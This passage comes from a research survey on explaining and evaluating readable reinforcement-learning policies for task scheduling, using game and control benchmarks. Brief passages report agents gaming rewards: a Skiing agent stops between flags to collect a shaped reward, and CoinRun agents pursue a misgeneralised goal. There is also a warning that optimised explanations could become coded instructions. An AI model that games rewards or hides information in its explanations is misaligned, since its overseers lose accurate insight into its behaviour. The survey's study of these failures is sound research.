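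Even a very accurate model of the environment can have this problem. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a causal model predicted the next state almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.997. The experiment measured how strongly each feature of the current state affects the next state, and used the model to predict what a different action would have led to. This helps explain the consequences of an action, but it doesn't show which features the policy used to choose it. The experiment compared the causal attributions only with random ones. The causal attributions varied 82 per cent less, but a stable explanation can still be wrong, and random attributions are an easy baseline to beat.

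#### Causal state distillation

Lu and colleagues try to link reward parts to features while the agent is learning. Their method, causal state distillation, learns a mask for each reward type that keeps some parts of the state and removes others. Training pushes the masks towards three properties. What a mask keeps should be enough to predict its reward type, should include as little else as possible, and should contain little information about the other reward types. (Despite the name, this is not distillation in the earlier sense.)

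For the choice between G and H, such a method might keep due dates for the deadline reward and machine temperature for the energy reward. An explanation could then connect G's advantage of 5 on deadlines to its due date. But the method aims to keep the masks separate, and processing time affects both deadlines and throughput. If one mask omits processing time, a user may conclude it matters only for the other reward.

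The version of the method that predicts immediate reward can also leave out information that matters later. A task due next week may have no effect on today's deadline penalty, even though starting it today prevents a penalty later. A mask could therefore drop the task's due date and still predict today's reward correctly. Lu and colleagues also have a version that predicts Q values, which suits this case better because Q values include later rewards.

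Researchers also have to decide in advance which parts of the state are not causes. Lu and colleagues give the displayed score in Atari games as an example, and train their model to ignore changes in such parts. This is sensible when building an agent, since the display doesn't affect the game, but it would be a mistake when explaining an existing agent, which may respond to the score. Atrey and colleagues found that changing only the displayed score in Amidar changed how well their agent played.

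### Policy-level summaries

The methods so far explain one choice at a time, but some patterns appear only over a sequence of choices. Suppose a machine needs an hour of cleaning whenever it switches colour. It is set up for blue, and four blue jobs and two red ones are waiting. Each job takes an hour, and one red job is due in five hours. The network does all the blue jobs first.

| Hour (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
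|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue | Cleaning | Red, due after hour 5 | Red |

At each of the first four choices, a feature attribution might highlight that the job's colour matches the machine's. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but none shows that the network keeps postponing the red job until it is late. A reward difference would include the expected late penalty but wouldn't show when it arises. The sequence of choices shows both the repeated postponement and the late job that results.

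A policy-level summary shows a selection of such situations to convey how the agent behaves in general. Saulières describes summaries made of sequences of states and actions, or of single critical states. HIGHLIGHTS, a well-known method for choosing which states to show, ranks them by the gap between their highest and lowest Q values, similar to how VIPER weights states. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids showing similar states.

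A summary of important states can misrepresent ordinary ones. Suppose a scheduler makes 1,000 choices in a week. In 50 of them a hospital order is waiting, and the scheduler does it first. In the other 950 it does the shortest job. The hospital choices have the largest gaps in Q value, so a summary of the top ten shows only hospital orders. A dispatcher would learn how the scheduler handles hospital orders but nothing about the other 95 per cent of its choices.

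Huber and colleagues had a related problem when they needed ten game states to stand in for 1,000 while tuning their saliency methods. They judged each selection by whether it ranked 28 parameter settings in the same order as the full set. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did worse than random selection unless they required the chosen states to be very different from one another. Although they tested how well the states represented the full set for tuning, not what people learn from a summary, the result suggests that a summary for dispatchers should include a random sample of ordinary choices as well as the critical ones, and state what share of all choices each kind represents.

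## Do the observed features carry what the choice depends on?

A policy can only use the features it receives. If two states have the same observed features but different best tasks, the policy treats them alike and chooses wrongly in at least one. This problem, called aliasing, results from partial observability and affects readable rules and neural networks equally.

### The cost of a hidden feature

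Suppose a repair crew has two requests, J and K, which take an hour each. One fault is severe and incurs a penalty of 10 for every hour until the crew fixes it, while the other is minor and incurs a penalty of 2 an hour. The records show that J has waited longer but don't show severity. In 70 per cent of such cases, J has the severe fault.

| Policy (invented) | Cost if J is severe (70%) | Cost if K is severe (30%) | Average cost |
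|---|---|---|---|
| J first | 14 | 22 | 16.4 |
| K first | 22 | 14 | 19.6 |
| Severe fault first | 14 | 14 | 14.0 |

No policy that uses only the recorded features can average less than 16.4. The unavoidable loss is 2.4 per pair, which is the 30 per cent chance of a wrong choice times the loss of 8 from each wrong choice. More training, a larger network or choosing at random wouldn't reduce it.

"J went first because it had waited longer" correctly explains the first policy's choice, even when K was severe. But the explanation doesn't show that the records leave out severity, which should have decided the order.

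Readable policies for games have the same problem. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent playing Seaquest can't learn to act on its oxygen level if the list of objects leaves out the oxygen bar. In MsPacman, object-extraction software may treat the maze walls as background, although the player needs them to navigate. ProRL reduces a job shop to five concepts, so its programs may be unable to distinguish two shops that need different rules.

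### What memory adds

Past observations can partly make up for a hidden feature. Suppose one of the two customers always phones again before the crew is free, and in 80 per cent of cases this customer has the severe fault. The call is over by the time the crew chooses, so the policy can use it only if the policy keeps a record of it. Putting the caller first reduces the loss from 2.4 to 1.6, because this choice is wrong in only 20 per cent of cases.

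This rule is still readable because one named feature, "has phoned again", contains all the relevant history, as the list of completed subtasks does in Coffee and Mail. But explaining a choice now requires mentioning the past, since the same waiting times can lead to different choices on different days.

Longer histories are harder to read. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations. A policy can reduce them to one number, the probability that a fault is severe. If K's customer phones, for example, this probability rises from 0.30 to

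0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

"Do the task most likely to be severe" is a short rule, but a person simulating it has to repeat this calculation after every event. A recurrent network instead carries a list of learned numbers from one step to the next. These numbers have no names, so anyone explaining a choice has to work out both what they represent and how the network uses them.

### Selecting concepts that separate decisions

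Sometimes the raw state contains the necessary information, and the problem is deciding which features to compute from it. Each extra feature makes the policy harder to read. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the selection of features. Its method starts with a bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a ball's horizontal velocity is below −1, and keeps at most k of them, chosen to separate states that call for different decisions.

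#### An example with four states

In their example, an agent moves around a ring of four states and can step left, step right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing for each step it begins in state 2 or 4. The policy may use only one of two concepts: whether the state's number is even, or whether it is divisible by 3.

With the first concept, the agent can stay in odd states and move on from even ones, which is the best policy. With the second, states 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so the agent must do the same thing in all three. Staying would trap it in state 2 or 4 without reward. Its best policy is to keep stepping right until it reaches state 3, so it leaves state 1 even though it should stay there.

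| Starting state | Return using "even" | Return using "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

Raman and colleagues report returns of 9.5 and 9.1. They don't state the discount factor, but the table gives the same returns with a factor of 0.9 and equally likely starting states.

To measure how much two states differ, they use the Q-distance,

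D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, and the values of the other two actions differ by only 0.1 between the states, so the distance between these states is 1.9. The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that the concepts fail to separate. It is 0 for the concept "even" and 1.9 for "divisible by 3".

An earlier theorem implies that the best policy using the selected concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² from any starting state, so it loses nothing if ε is 0. For "divisible by 3", the bound is 380, although the actual loss is at most 0.9 and no state is worth more than 10. The bound is therefore little help in estimating how much would be lost by using a particular set of concepts.

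#### The selection algorithm

The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from a trained policy and works as follows:

1. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Estimate the Q values and calculate the distance between each pair of states.
3. Select at most k concepts so that the pairs they fail to separate have the smallest possible total distance.
4. Train a new policy that uses only these concepts.

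The selected concepts must also separate a minimum share of the pairs whose best actions differ. In the main experiments, this minimum was 75 per cent. The following pairs show why this matters for task choices.

| Difference between the two states (invented) | Q values of tasks G and H in the first state | Q values in the second state | Distance | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the queue | 22 and 20 | 12 and 10 | 10 | G in both |
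| Which task is urgent | 10 and 9 | 9 and 10 | 1 | G, then H |

If we judge by distance alone, a concept for queue length appears ten times as important as one for urgency, although only urgency changes which task goes first. The 75 per cent condition limits this problem but doesn't remove it. As with saliency maps, the change in the gap between G and H is a better guide to the choice. This change is 0 for the first pair of states and 2 for the second.

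Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard. The proof uses pairs of equally likely states with opposite best actions, where the right action earns w and the wrong one earns nothing. A policy that can't tell the two states apart earns w/2 on average, the same kind of loss as when severity is hidden. In practice the search was fast because few combinations of concepts occurred. In Pong, 200,000 steps of play contained only 1,951 distinct combinations of the 228 candidate concepts, and selection took less than ten minutes.

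Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version of DRS than the one they tested finds the smallest possible ε. The stricter version must separate pairs in order of distance, largest first, and has no minimum share. They dropped the ordering in their experiments because it made performance worse. They also prove that errors of up to δ in the Q values increase the stricter version's ε by at most 4δ.

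#### What the experiments found

The researchers compared DRS with three other ways of selecting concepts: at random, by how much they vary, and by how well they account for differences in Q values. When each method kept a quarter of the concepts and the concept values were exact, DRS outperformed the best alternative by 159 per cent in CartPole, 44 per cent in simulated insulin dosing, 28 per cent in the grid world MiniGrid and 5 per cent in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, while the two non-random alternatives left them out.

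In another test, on bird photographs, DRS selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that people had selected. But the method that selects the concepts that vary most did too, so this result doesn't show that selecting by decision relevance works better.

The experiments don't include a scheduling problem. The final policies are also still neural networks, so a reader knows which concepts a policy receives but not the rule it applies to them. In Pong, for example, two hidden layers of 256 units combine the selected concepts. DRS also can't add a concept that the bank lacks, so if no candidate reflects severity, J and K remain aliased whichever concepts it keeps.

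### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A policy may follow a proxy, a feature that merely accompanies the right one, even when the right one is available. Suppose the repair records do include severity, but in 99 per cent of training cases the severe fault is in the older building. A policy that always puts the older building first loses 0.08 per pair in training. If owners then renovate the old buildings and the severe fault becomes equally likely to be in either building, the loss rises to 4 per pair.

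The best-known example among readable policies comes from Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which have a concept bottleneck, meaning that they must base every decision on named concepts. One component lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and fixed functions then calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and VIPER converts it into a decision tree.

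In the state that Delfosse and colleagues show, the Pong tree chose its move based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and that the vertical positions of the two had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

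Saliency maps had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. To test what they had inferred from the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary networks dropped to the level of random play.

This test alone leaves some doubt, because networks never see a missing paddle in training and it could confuse them for other reasons. A fairer test keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after returning the ball, which mainly breaks the link between paddle and ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this fairer test on networks trained with six algorithms. Possible scores range from −21 to 21.

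| Training algorithm | Normal game | Opponent stands still after returning the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's change was within the margin of error, so training on the normal game doesn't always produce this dependence. The variant isn't harder for people, who improved on 13 of 15 modified games in one study, including Pong.

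Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, up from 17.2, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Kohler and colleagues later made a similar correction by changing one feature in an extracted program, without retraining. In both cases, people had to judge that the policy didn't need the opponent's position, which isn't obvious because a player might use it to aim.

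Named objects make such faults easier to find but don't prevent them. Blüml and colleagues report that SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent of their performance on nine of the 15 modified games, and more on the others. Beylier and colleagues added a distracting second ball to Pong and found that agents trained with both balls concentrated on the one that earned points but still interacted with the other. *JAXtari* (2026), a library of Atari games, includes the stationary-opponent test as a ready-made option, so researchers can now run it routinely.

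The Pong case is closely related to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and still headed for the end. The Pong agents did not remain as competent, and often failed even to reach the ball when the opponent was hidden. A scheduler that favours older buildings would be more like the CoinRun agents. After the renovations, it would keep serving those buildings promptly and consistently, and nothing in its behaviour would look like a malfunction.

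### Features that are misunderstood or wrongly measured

A feature's name can leave its definition unclear. Suppose a customer ordered task L ten hours ago, but its material arrived only one hour ago. Task M was ordered six hours ago, and its material arrived five hours ago. "Longest waiting time first" picks L if waiting time is counted from the order, but M if it is counted from when work could begin. A dispatcher who assumes the wrong definition will misunderstand the explanation even though the policy and its data are correct.

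Measurement errors cause a different problem, because a priority rule tends to pick tasks whose errors raise their priority. Suppose ten tasks all take two hours, but the recorded estimate for each is equally likely to be one hour or three. The shortest-processing-time-first rule will pick a task with a one-hour estimate unless all ten estimates are three hours, so it does this 99.9 per cent of the time. The estimates are right on average, but the explanation "this task went first because it takes an hour" almost always gives half the task's true duration.

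Errors can also make different states look alike. If two states differ in one concept, and each reading is correct 85 per cent of the time with independent errors, the readings differ in only 74.5 per cent of cases. This includes the 2.25 per cent in which both readings are wrong and each state looks like the other. Raman and colleagues' second version of DRS allows for such errors, but it counts these swapped states as successfully separated. In their CartPole experiments, performance reached at most 43 out of 100 when concept values were 85 per cent accurate, compared with 77 for three concepts at 95 per cent accuracy.

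Training with noisy features can help agents cope with detection errors. Delfosse and colleagues made their object detector miss 5 per cent of objects and shifted the positions by random amounts, typically about three pixels. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as agents trained without them on every game except Kangaroo. These agents used neural networks to choose actions, so the result may not hold for decision trees. The experiment also didn't test what happens when errors first appear after training. The main experiments used almost perfect object positions from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) instead builds SCoBots from components trained without labelled examples.

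People can notice and correct wrong values in named features. Raman and colleagues simulated this by replacing a random half of the concept values with the true ones. Policies built on concepts selected by DRS had the highest reward both before and after the corrections. However, the simulated corrections were always right, and a busy dispatcher might make mistakes.

### Features that submitters can influence

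People who submit tasks may misreport features to get their work done sooner. Under the cμ rule, task A has a waiting cost of 6 and goes last, after B and C. A's owner can see from the flip point that A would tie with B at a waiting cost of 12. If the owner claims 13, A's score becomes 4.33 and A goes first. The false claim lowers A's true cost by 18 but raises the combined true cost of B and C by 27, so the total rises from 55 to 64.

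The policy still works as designed, and the explanation "A went first because it has the highest score" is true. Publishing the formula makes it easier for owners to work out what to claim, but it also lets B's owner see that A's position depends on its claimed cost and ask for evidence. Hiding the formula would protect the scheduler only until owners learned by trial and error which claims work.

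People can manipulate some rules without saying anything false. Under shortest processing time first, A's owner could split the three-hour task into three one-hour tasks and move them ahead of C. Splitting doesn't help under the cμ rule if the pieces share the waiting cost, because each piece would have a cost of 2 and a duration of one hour, which gives the same score as before.

High average accuracy gives little protection against deliberate errors. Raman and colleagues prove that an adversary who can change each concept's value in just one state can make the two most different states look identical. In a scheduler, a few false reports can therefore do serious damage if they concern the right tasks. Features that the system records itself, such as arrival times, are harder to manipulate than features that owners report.

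A learning agent can exploit a feature too, if the reward depends on it. In the game Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the next pair of flags, to encourage the agent to ski between them. The agent learned to stop there instead, and the researchers corrected this by also rewarding speed.

### When a feature changes its meaning

What a feature measures can also change after deployment while its name stays the same. For example, a software update might add four hours of delivery time to every recorded duration.

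| Task (invented) | cμ score before the update | cμ score after the update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/3 = 2.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| B | 4/1 = 4.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| C | 5/2 = 2.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The order changes from B, C, A to A, C, B, the most expensive order possible. The formula is the same, and each score still explains the choice correctly. A user could find the fault by comparing the recorded durations with the hours the worker actually spent on each task.

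The damage a change does depends on the form of the rule. If the update had only converted hours to minutes, it would have divided every cμ score by 60 and left the order the same. But a tree that tests whether a task lasts "1 or less" would no longer give any of the three tasks high priority.

A policy can also cause the change. Once customers learn that phoning again moves them forward, those with minor faults will phone too. If the caller has the severe fault only half the time, putting the caller first loses 4 per pair, more than the 2.4 lost by ignoring the calls and always starting with J.

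### Evidence from deployed schedulers

How much a wrong feature can affect the schedule depends on what the system does with the learned component's output. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, December 2025) reviews complete scheduling systems, from stating the problem to releasing the schedule. Its revised version covers literature found up to August 2026. The review classifies 101 studies, partly by which component finally determines the schedule's content.

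In a solver-led system, a learned model may suggest a starting schedule, but a conventional optimiser can overwrite it. A misleading feature might then only waste computing time, provided the optimiser doesn't rely on the same feature. In a model-led system, no later component can replace the learned choices that go into the schedule. A policy that always starts the task with the highest learned score is model-led, so an error in a feature directly changes the order of work.

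Many systems check a schedule before releasing it. Liu and colleagues treat a component that can only check or veto a schedule as assurance, separate from the components that form the schedule. Such a check can miss errors if its own data are wrong. After the software update in the example, a check that used the same recorded durations would pass the order A, C, B, but one that used actual working times could detect the error.

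In their review, Liu and colleagues find support for learned schedulers under specified operating conditions, but no common basis for judging their long-run performance in the field. They also caution that a system in use doesn't necessarily release its schedules automatically. We may therefore learn little from a reported deployment about what happens when a feature changes and nobody reviews the result. Liu and colleagues conclude that better model performance alone doesn't justify giving a model more authority to release schedules. A model can score well on historical data because its features kept the same meaning throughout, and that score wouldn't show how the model behaves once the meaning changes.

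## How is readability measured, and what does it cost in performance?

A policy that receives all the right features can still be too long for anyone to read. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that simulatability can refer either to the work of calculating one output by hand or to the size of the whole model. A dispatcher who asks why a job went first has to work through one choice, while an engineer who has to approve the policy needs to read all of it.

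Suppose a scheduler chooses among four tasks with two features each.

| Policy (invented) | Work for one choice | Reading for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 12 tests on every path | 12 comparisons | 4,095 tests |
| Network with two hidden layers of eight units | 160 multiplications, plus additions | 180 numbers |
| Priority score with two weights | 8 multiplications, 4 additions and 3 comparisons | 2 numbers |

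A reader can follow one path through the tree in a minute but would need days to read the whole tree. The whole network is quicker to read than the tree, at least if reading a number counts as understanding it, but a single decision takes longer to follow. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, since a deep tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network.

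### Unfolding policies into plain Python

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured both kinds of effort without human readers. They distilled trained neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies of four classes, using behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER's weighted variant.

| Policy class | How it picks an action | Sizes |
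|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | Computes a weighted sum of the features for each action | Set by the number of features and actions |
| Decision tree | Tests one feature at a time | 4 to 128 nodes |
| Oblique tree | Tests a weighted sum of features at each node | 4 to 128 nodes |
| Small neural network | Passes the features through layers of weighted sums | 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 |

The policies covered eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games in which the features describe objects on the screen. About 35,000 policies were for the classic control problems and only about 400 for Atari.

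A software library usually runs a policy with a single command, which hides the arithmetic. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, with every operation written out and carried out in sequence. They print one example, a linear policy for MountainCar. In this problem, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth. With position p and velocity v, the scores are:

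- Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- Don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, when the car is moving right at v = 0.01, the three actions score −0.218, −0.302 and 0.518, so the policy pushes right. At the same position, it pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009. Each choice takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons.

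The average time a computer needs to calculate one action and the program's size in bytes serve as proxies for the effort of working out a choice by hand and of reading the whole policy, respectively. Without unfolding, policies of the same class scored almost the same on these measures regardless of how many parameters they had, so the measures were of little use.

### Results for 16 environments

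Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by calculation time, but when it was measured by program size, networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

No class of policy had the best trade-off between reward and readability in every environment. A small network had the best trade-off on LunarLander and a tree had the best on Pong, whichever measure the researchers used. They counted an environment as solved when a policy reached a set reward, such as 14 points in Pong or 2,000 in Seaquest. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

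To find out which environments allow readable policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict readability from seven attributes of the environment. The number of features, or state dimension, mattered most, accounting for 81 per cent of the total importance in predicting calculation time and 36 per cent in predicting program size. This is partly because a linear policy needs one weight for each feature and action, which makes 120 weights for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest. With only 16 environments, the number of features may also be a proxy for other differences between them.

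The researchers also measured how long it takes to formally verify a network. A solver receives a range of states and a range of actions, and determines whether the policy could ever take one of those actions in one of those states. For example, an engineer could check whether the scheduler would ever pick something else while a hospital order is waiting. If the solver proves that it never would, hospital orders always go first.

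Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries per environment and reported the times for those where the solver proved that the queried action could not occur. Verification took much longer for larger and slower networks, in line with an earlier claim that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The comparison left out trees because they need a different solver, whose times would not be comparable. The result therefore favours small networks over large ones but doesn't show that trees are easier to verify than networks.

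### Does machine time measure human effort?

There are reasons to doubt that calculation time and program size measure readability well. Python takes about as long to multiply two decimals as to compare them, but a person can compare them at a glance and needs pencil and paper to multiply them. Calculation time may therefore understate the advantage of trees. Renaming a feature from "s[0]" to "waiting_time" makes a program easier to read, but it also makes the program longer, so it would be rated less readable by program size.

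Kohler and colleagues reply that studies with people are expensive, and that each one applies only to its own users, application and definition of readability. They also point out that their measures lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. That is a reasonable defence of the measures as a rough ranking, but it doesn't show that a policy that takes twice as long to calculate takes a person twice the effort to understand.

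In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested a similar measure on people. They counted the operations that plain Python needs to run a classifier on one input. In a decision tree, for example, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. They asked 1,000 people to calculate the output of three kinds of classifier by hand, and to say what the output would be after a small change to the input. The table covers the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

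| Classifier | Original output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people could not reliably tell how the network would respond to a change. They also took longer when the classifier needed more operations, which supports using calculation time as a measure of readability. But accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees, so the count predicts how long people take better than it predicts whether they answer correctly. The features were labelled with letters from a to e, so the study can't show how much a familiar name such as "deadline" helps.

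Researchers seldom time people as they work out what a reinforcement learning policy will do. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a study in which 30 people trained in reinforcement learning worked out which action a decision tree would take in MsPacman. The researchers recorded response times, but only for decision trees in one game, so the study can't show whether automated measures of readability rank different classes of policy correctly.

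### The dispute over performance

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that there was no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although many researchers expect a readable policy to perform worse than a network. People who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in its data, which makes the next version more accurate. Many problems also have a large "Rashomon set", a collection of different models that predict about equally well. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model. Rudin and colleagues suggest trying several very different algorithms, because similar results are a sign that a simple and accurate model exists.

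They conceded that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, and that in 2021 they knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and effective. They listed this as one of ten open challenges. A good readable policy is harder to find than a good readable classifier because an agent has to collect its own data, its actions affect later states, and rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them.

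#### A proof for mazes

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that a decision tree can be optimal for a class of problems in which an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting any of k rectangular obstacles.

In a two-dimensional maze, the method extends the edges of every obstacle into a grid of lines and adds two lines through the goal. Mansour and colleagues prove that the agent can always take a shortest route by going to a corner of its grid cell and then from one grid crossing to the next. The tree first finds the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the lists of vertical and horizontal lines. It then compares the lengths of the routes to the goal through each of the cell's corners, of which there are at most four. In d dimensions, the depth of the tree grows at most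 in proportion to log k + 2ᵈ.

A tree's depth measures only the work needed to make one choice. With 1,000 obstacles, the grid can have 2,001 lines in each direction. A person could work out a move with about 25 tests, 22 to locate the cell and three to pick the corner. But the grid has about four million cells, and the whole tree could have millions of leaves. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues treat the policy as interpretable because it is a tree. The proof shows that following a short path need not reduce performance, but not that anyone could read the whole policy.

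#### Later evidence

Newer experiments give mixed results on whether readability reduces performance. On Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that only fairly simple policies solved the game. They suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation, which keeps a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data. The decision tree in the MsPacman study also outperformed the PPO network. But no readable policy solved Seaquest, and on the simulated robots the distilled policies performed worse on average than the original networks. ProRL's scheduling programs beat a neural rule selector but usually lost to networks that choose operations directly.

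The amount of performance lost also depends on how short the policy has to be. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on the framework of Kohler and colleagues by pruning distilled trees in steps and measuring the reward after each one. Suppose a tree keeps a return of 100 as it shrinks from 127 tests to 15, but its return falls to 60 at seven tests. An engineer willing to read 15 tests would lose no performance, while one who will read only seven would lose 40% of the return. Much of the disagreement would disappear if researchers published the results for every tree size.

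Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, try to avoid losing performance by making only the top level of the policy readable. They argue that rules for individual joystick moves quickly become too complex to read. In their system, NEXUS, short rules pick a skill, such as surfacing for oxygen in Seaquest, and a neural network carries it out. They report that NEXUS is competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. The rules cover the choice between tasks, which is the part this kind of explanation needs.

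How much the rules explain depends on the version of NEXUS. In the fully symbolic version, fixed rules written by a person or a language model select the skill. In a mixed version, the rules only exclude unsuitable skills, and a network chooses among the rest. For example, if oxygen is low and an enemy is close, the rules may allow both surfacing and shooting, and they don't explain why the network picks one over the other.

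### Scoring by language models

A language model can also stand in for the human reader. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, score a program by how well a model can rebuild it from an explanation:

1. One copy of the model reads the program and explains it in plain language, without going line by line.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon and requests a new one if it finds any.
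3. A third copy sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries five times to write the program.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the best of the five attempts.

This measures reconstruction, although Kohler and colleagues describe it as a measure of perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. They consider it too slow for large experiments.

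Bashir and colleagues tested the score with GPT-4. Ten ordinary C programs all scored 1, while deliberately unreadable programs for the same problems all scored 0. The researchers then added lines that don't affect play to 20 programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, to make them harder to read.

| MicroRTS program | Share of actions that match | Share of match results that agree |
|---|---|---|
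| Original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| With 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| With 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Another program picked at random, for comparison | 0.733 | 0.615 |

The scores fall as expected. A reader could easily overrate a score of 0.73, because the last row shows that a random program from the same set does just as well. Many actions in the game are routine resource gathering, which most programs handle alike.

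The test also relies on the assumption that useless lines make a program less readable. Bashir and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human judgements, and they regard user studies as the gold standard. They warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the program's readers, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language. They also advise against training a system to maximise the score, because the explanations could turn into coded instructions for rebuilding the program.

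One of their examples shows that a perfect score can hide the loss of a priority rule, which matters for task choice. The original program gives priority to training workers over everything else that uses resources. The rebuilt program loses this ordering but behaves identically in the test matches, because at the start the player can't yet afford or produce anything else. The two programs might well choose differently in a match that began with more resources and buildings.

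Another approach is to give a language model an explanation and ask it to predict what the explained system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach for text classifiers. The classifier had mislabeled half the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when given only a task description and the class names. Explanations brought only small gains for three of the four models tested, and the pattern reversed for the fourth.

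Hiding the class names stops the models from simply solving the task, but it also allowed an "explanation" that only revealed which class each hidden label stood for to score higher than every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline in every comparison and testing more cases in which the classifier makes mistakes.

The same could happen with a scheduler. A language model that sees one order due today and another due next month will guess which goes first, regardless of the explanation. The useful test cases are contested choices and those in which the policy departs from the obvious order. Bashir and colleagues checked for this kind of guessing by asking GPT-4 to write a good program without an explanation. The result resembled the original programs less than those in any of their other comparisons.

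### From games to schedulers

Most of these measurements come from games, control problems and classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that choose between tasks. MicroRTS comes closest, because its programs prioritize which jobs get resources first. None of the 16 environments in the Kohler study is a scheduling problem.

The finding about state dimension may be the least transferable to choosing between tasks. A scheduler with ten waiting tasks and 18 features per task has 180 inputs, as many as Seaquest. A linear priority score would need only 18 weights because it applies the same ones to every task, but working out one choice by hand would still take 180 multiplications.

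## Do these explanations help people understand and choose?

A dispatcher could use an explanation to predict which job a scheduler will pick next, judge whether it gives more weight to deadlines or to energy, decide when to overrule it, or order jobs better herself. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with another. For example, if she knows that a scheduler always does the shortest job first, she can predict every choice without knowing whether the rule is any good. Knowing that a scheduler puts deadlines above energy wouldn't be enough for her to predict its choice between two jobs due on the same day.

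### Predicting what the policy will do

Paleja and colleagues tested their hardened decision trees on 20 university students, who used a tree and a neural network to work out which of just three tasks a scheduler would pick. The researchers made both models as small as they could without losing much accuracy, and rounded the weights to the nearest quarter so that people could do the arithmetic in a reasonable time.

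Students rated the trees as easier to understand (p < 0.05) and worked out the trees' answers faster and more accurately (p < 0.01 for both). The paper gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear whether a tree saved people seconds or minutes. With a sample of 20, a study usually detects only fairly large differences and estimates their size poorly.

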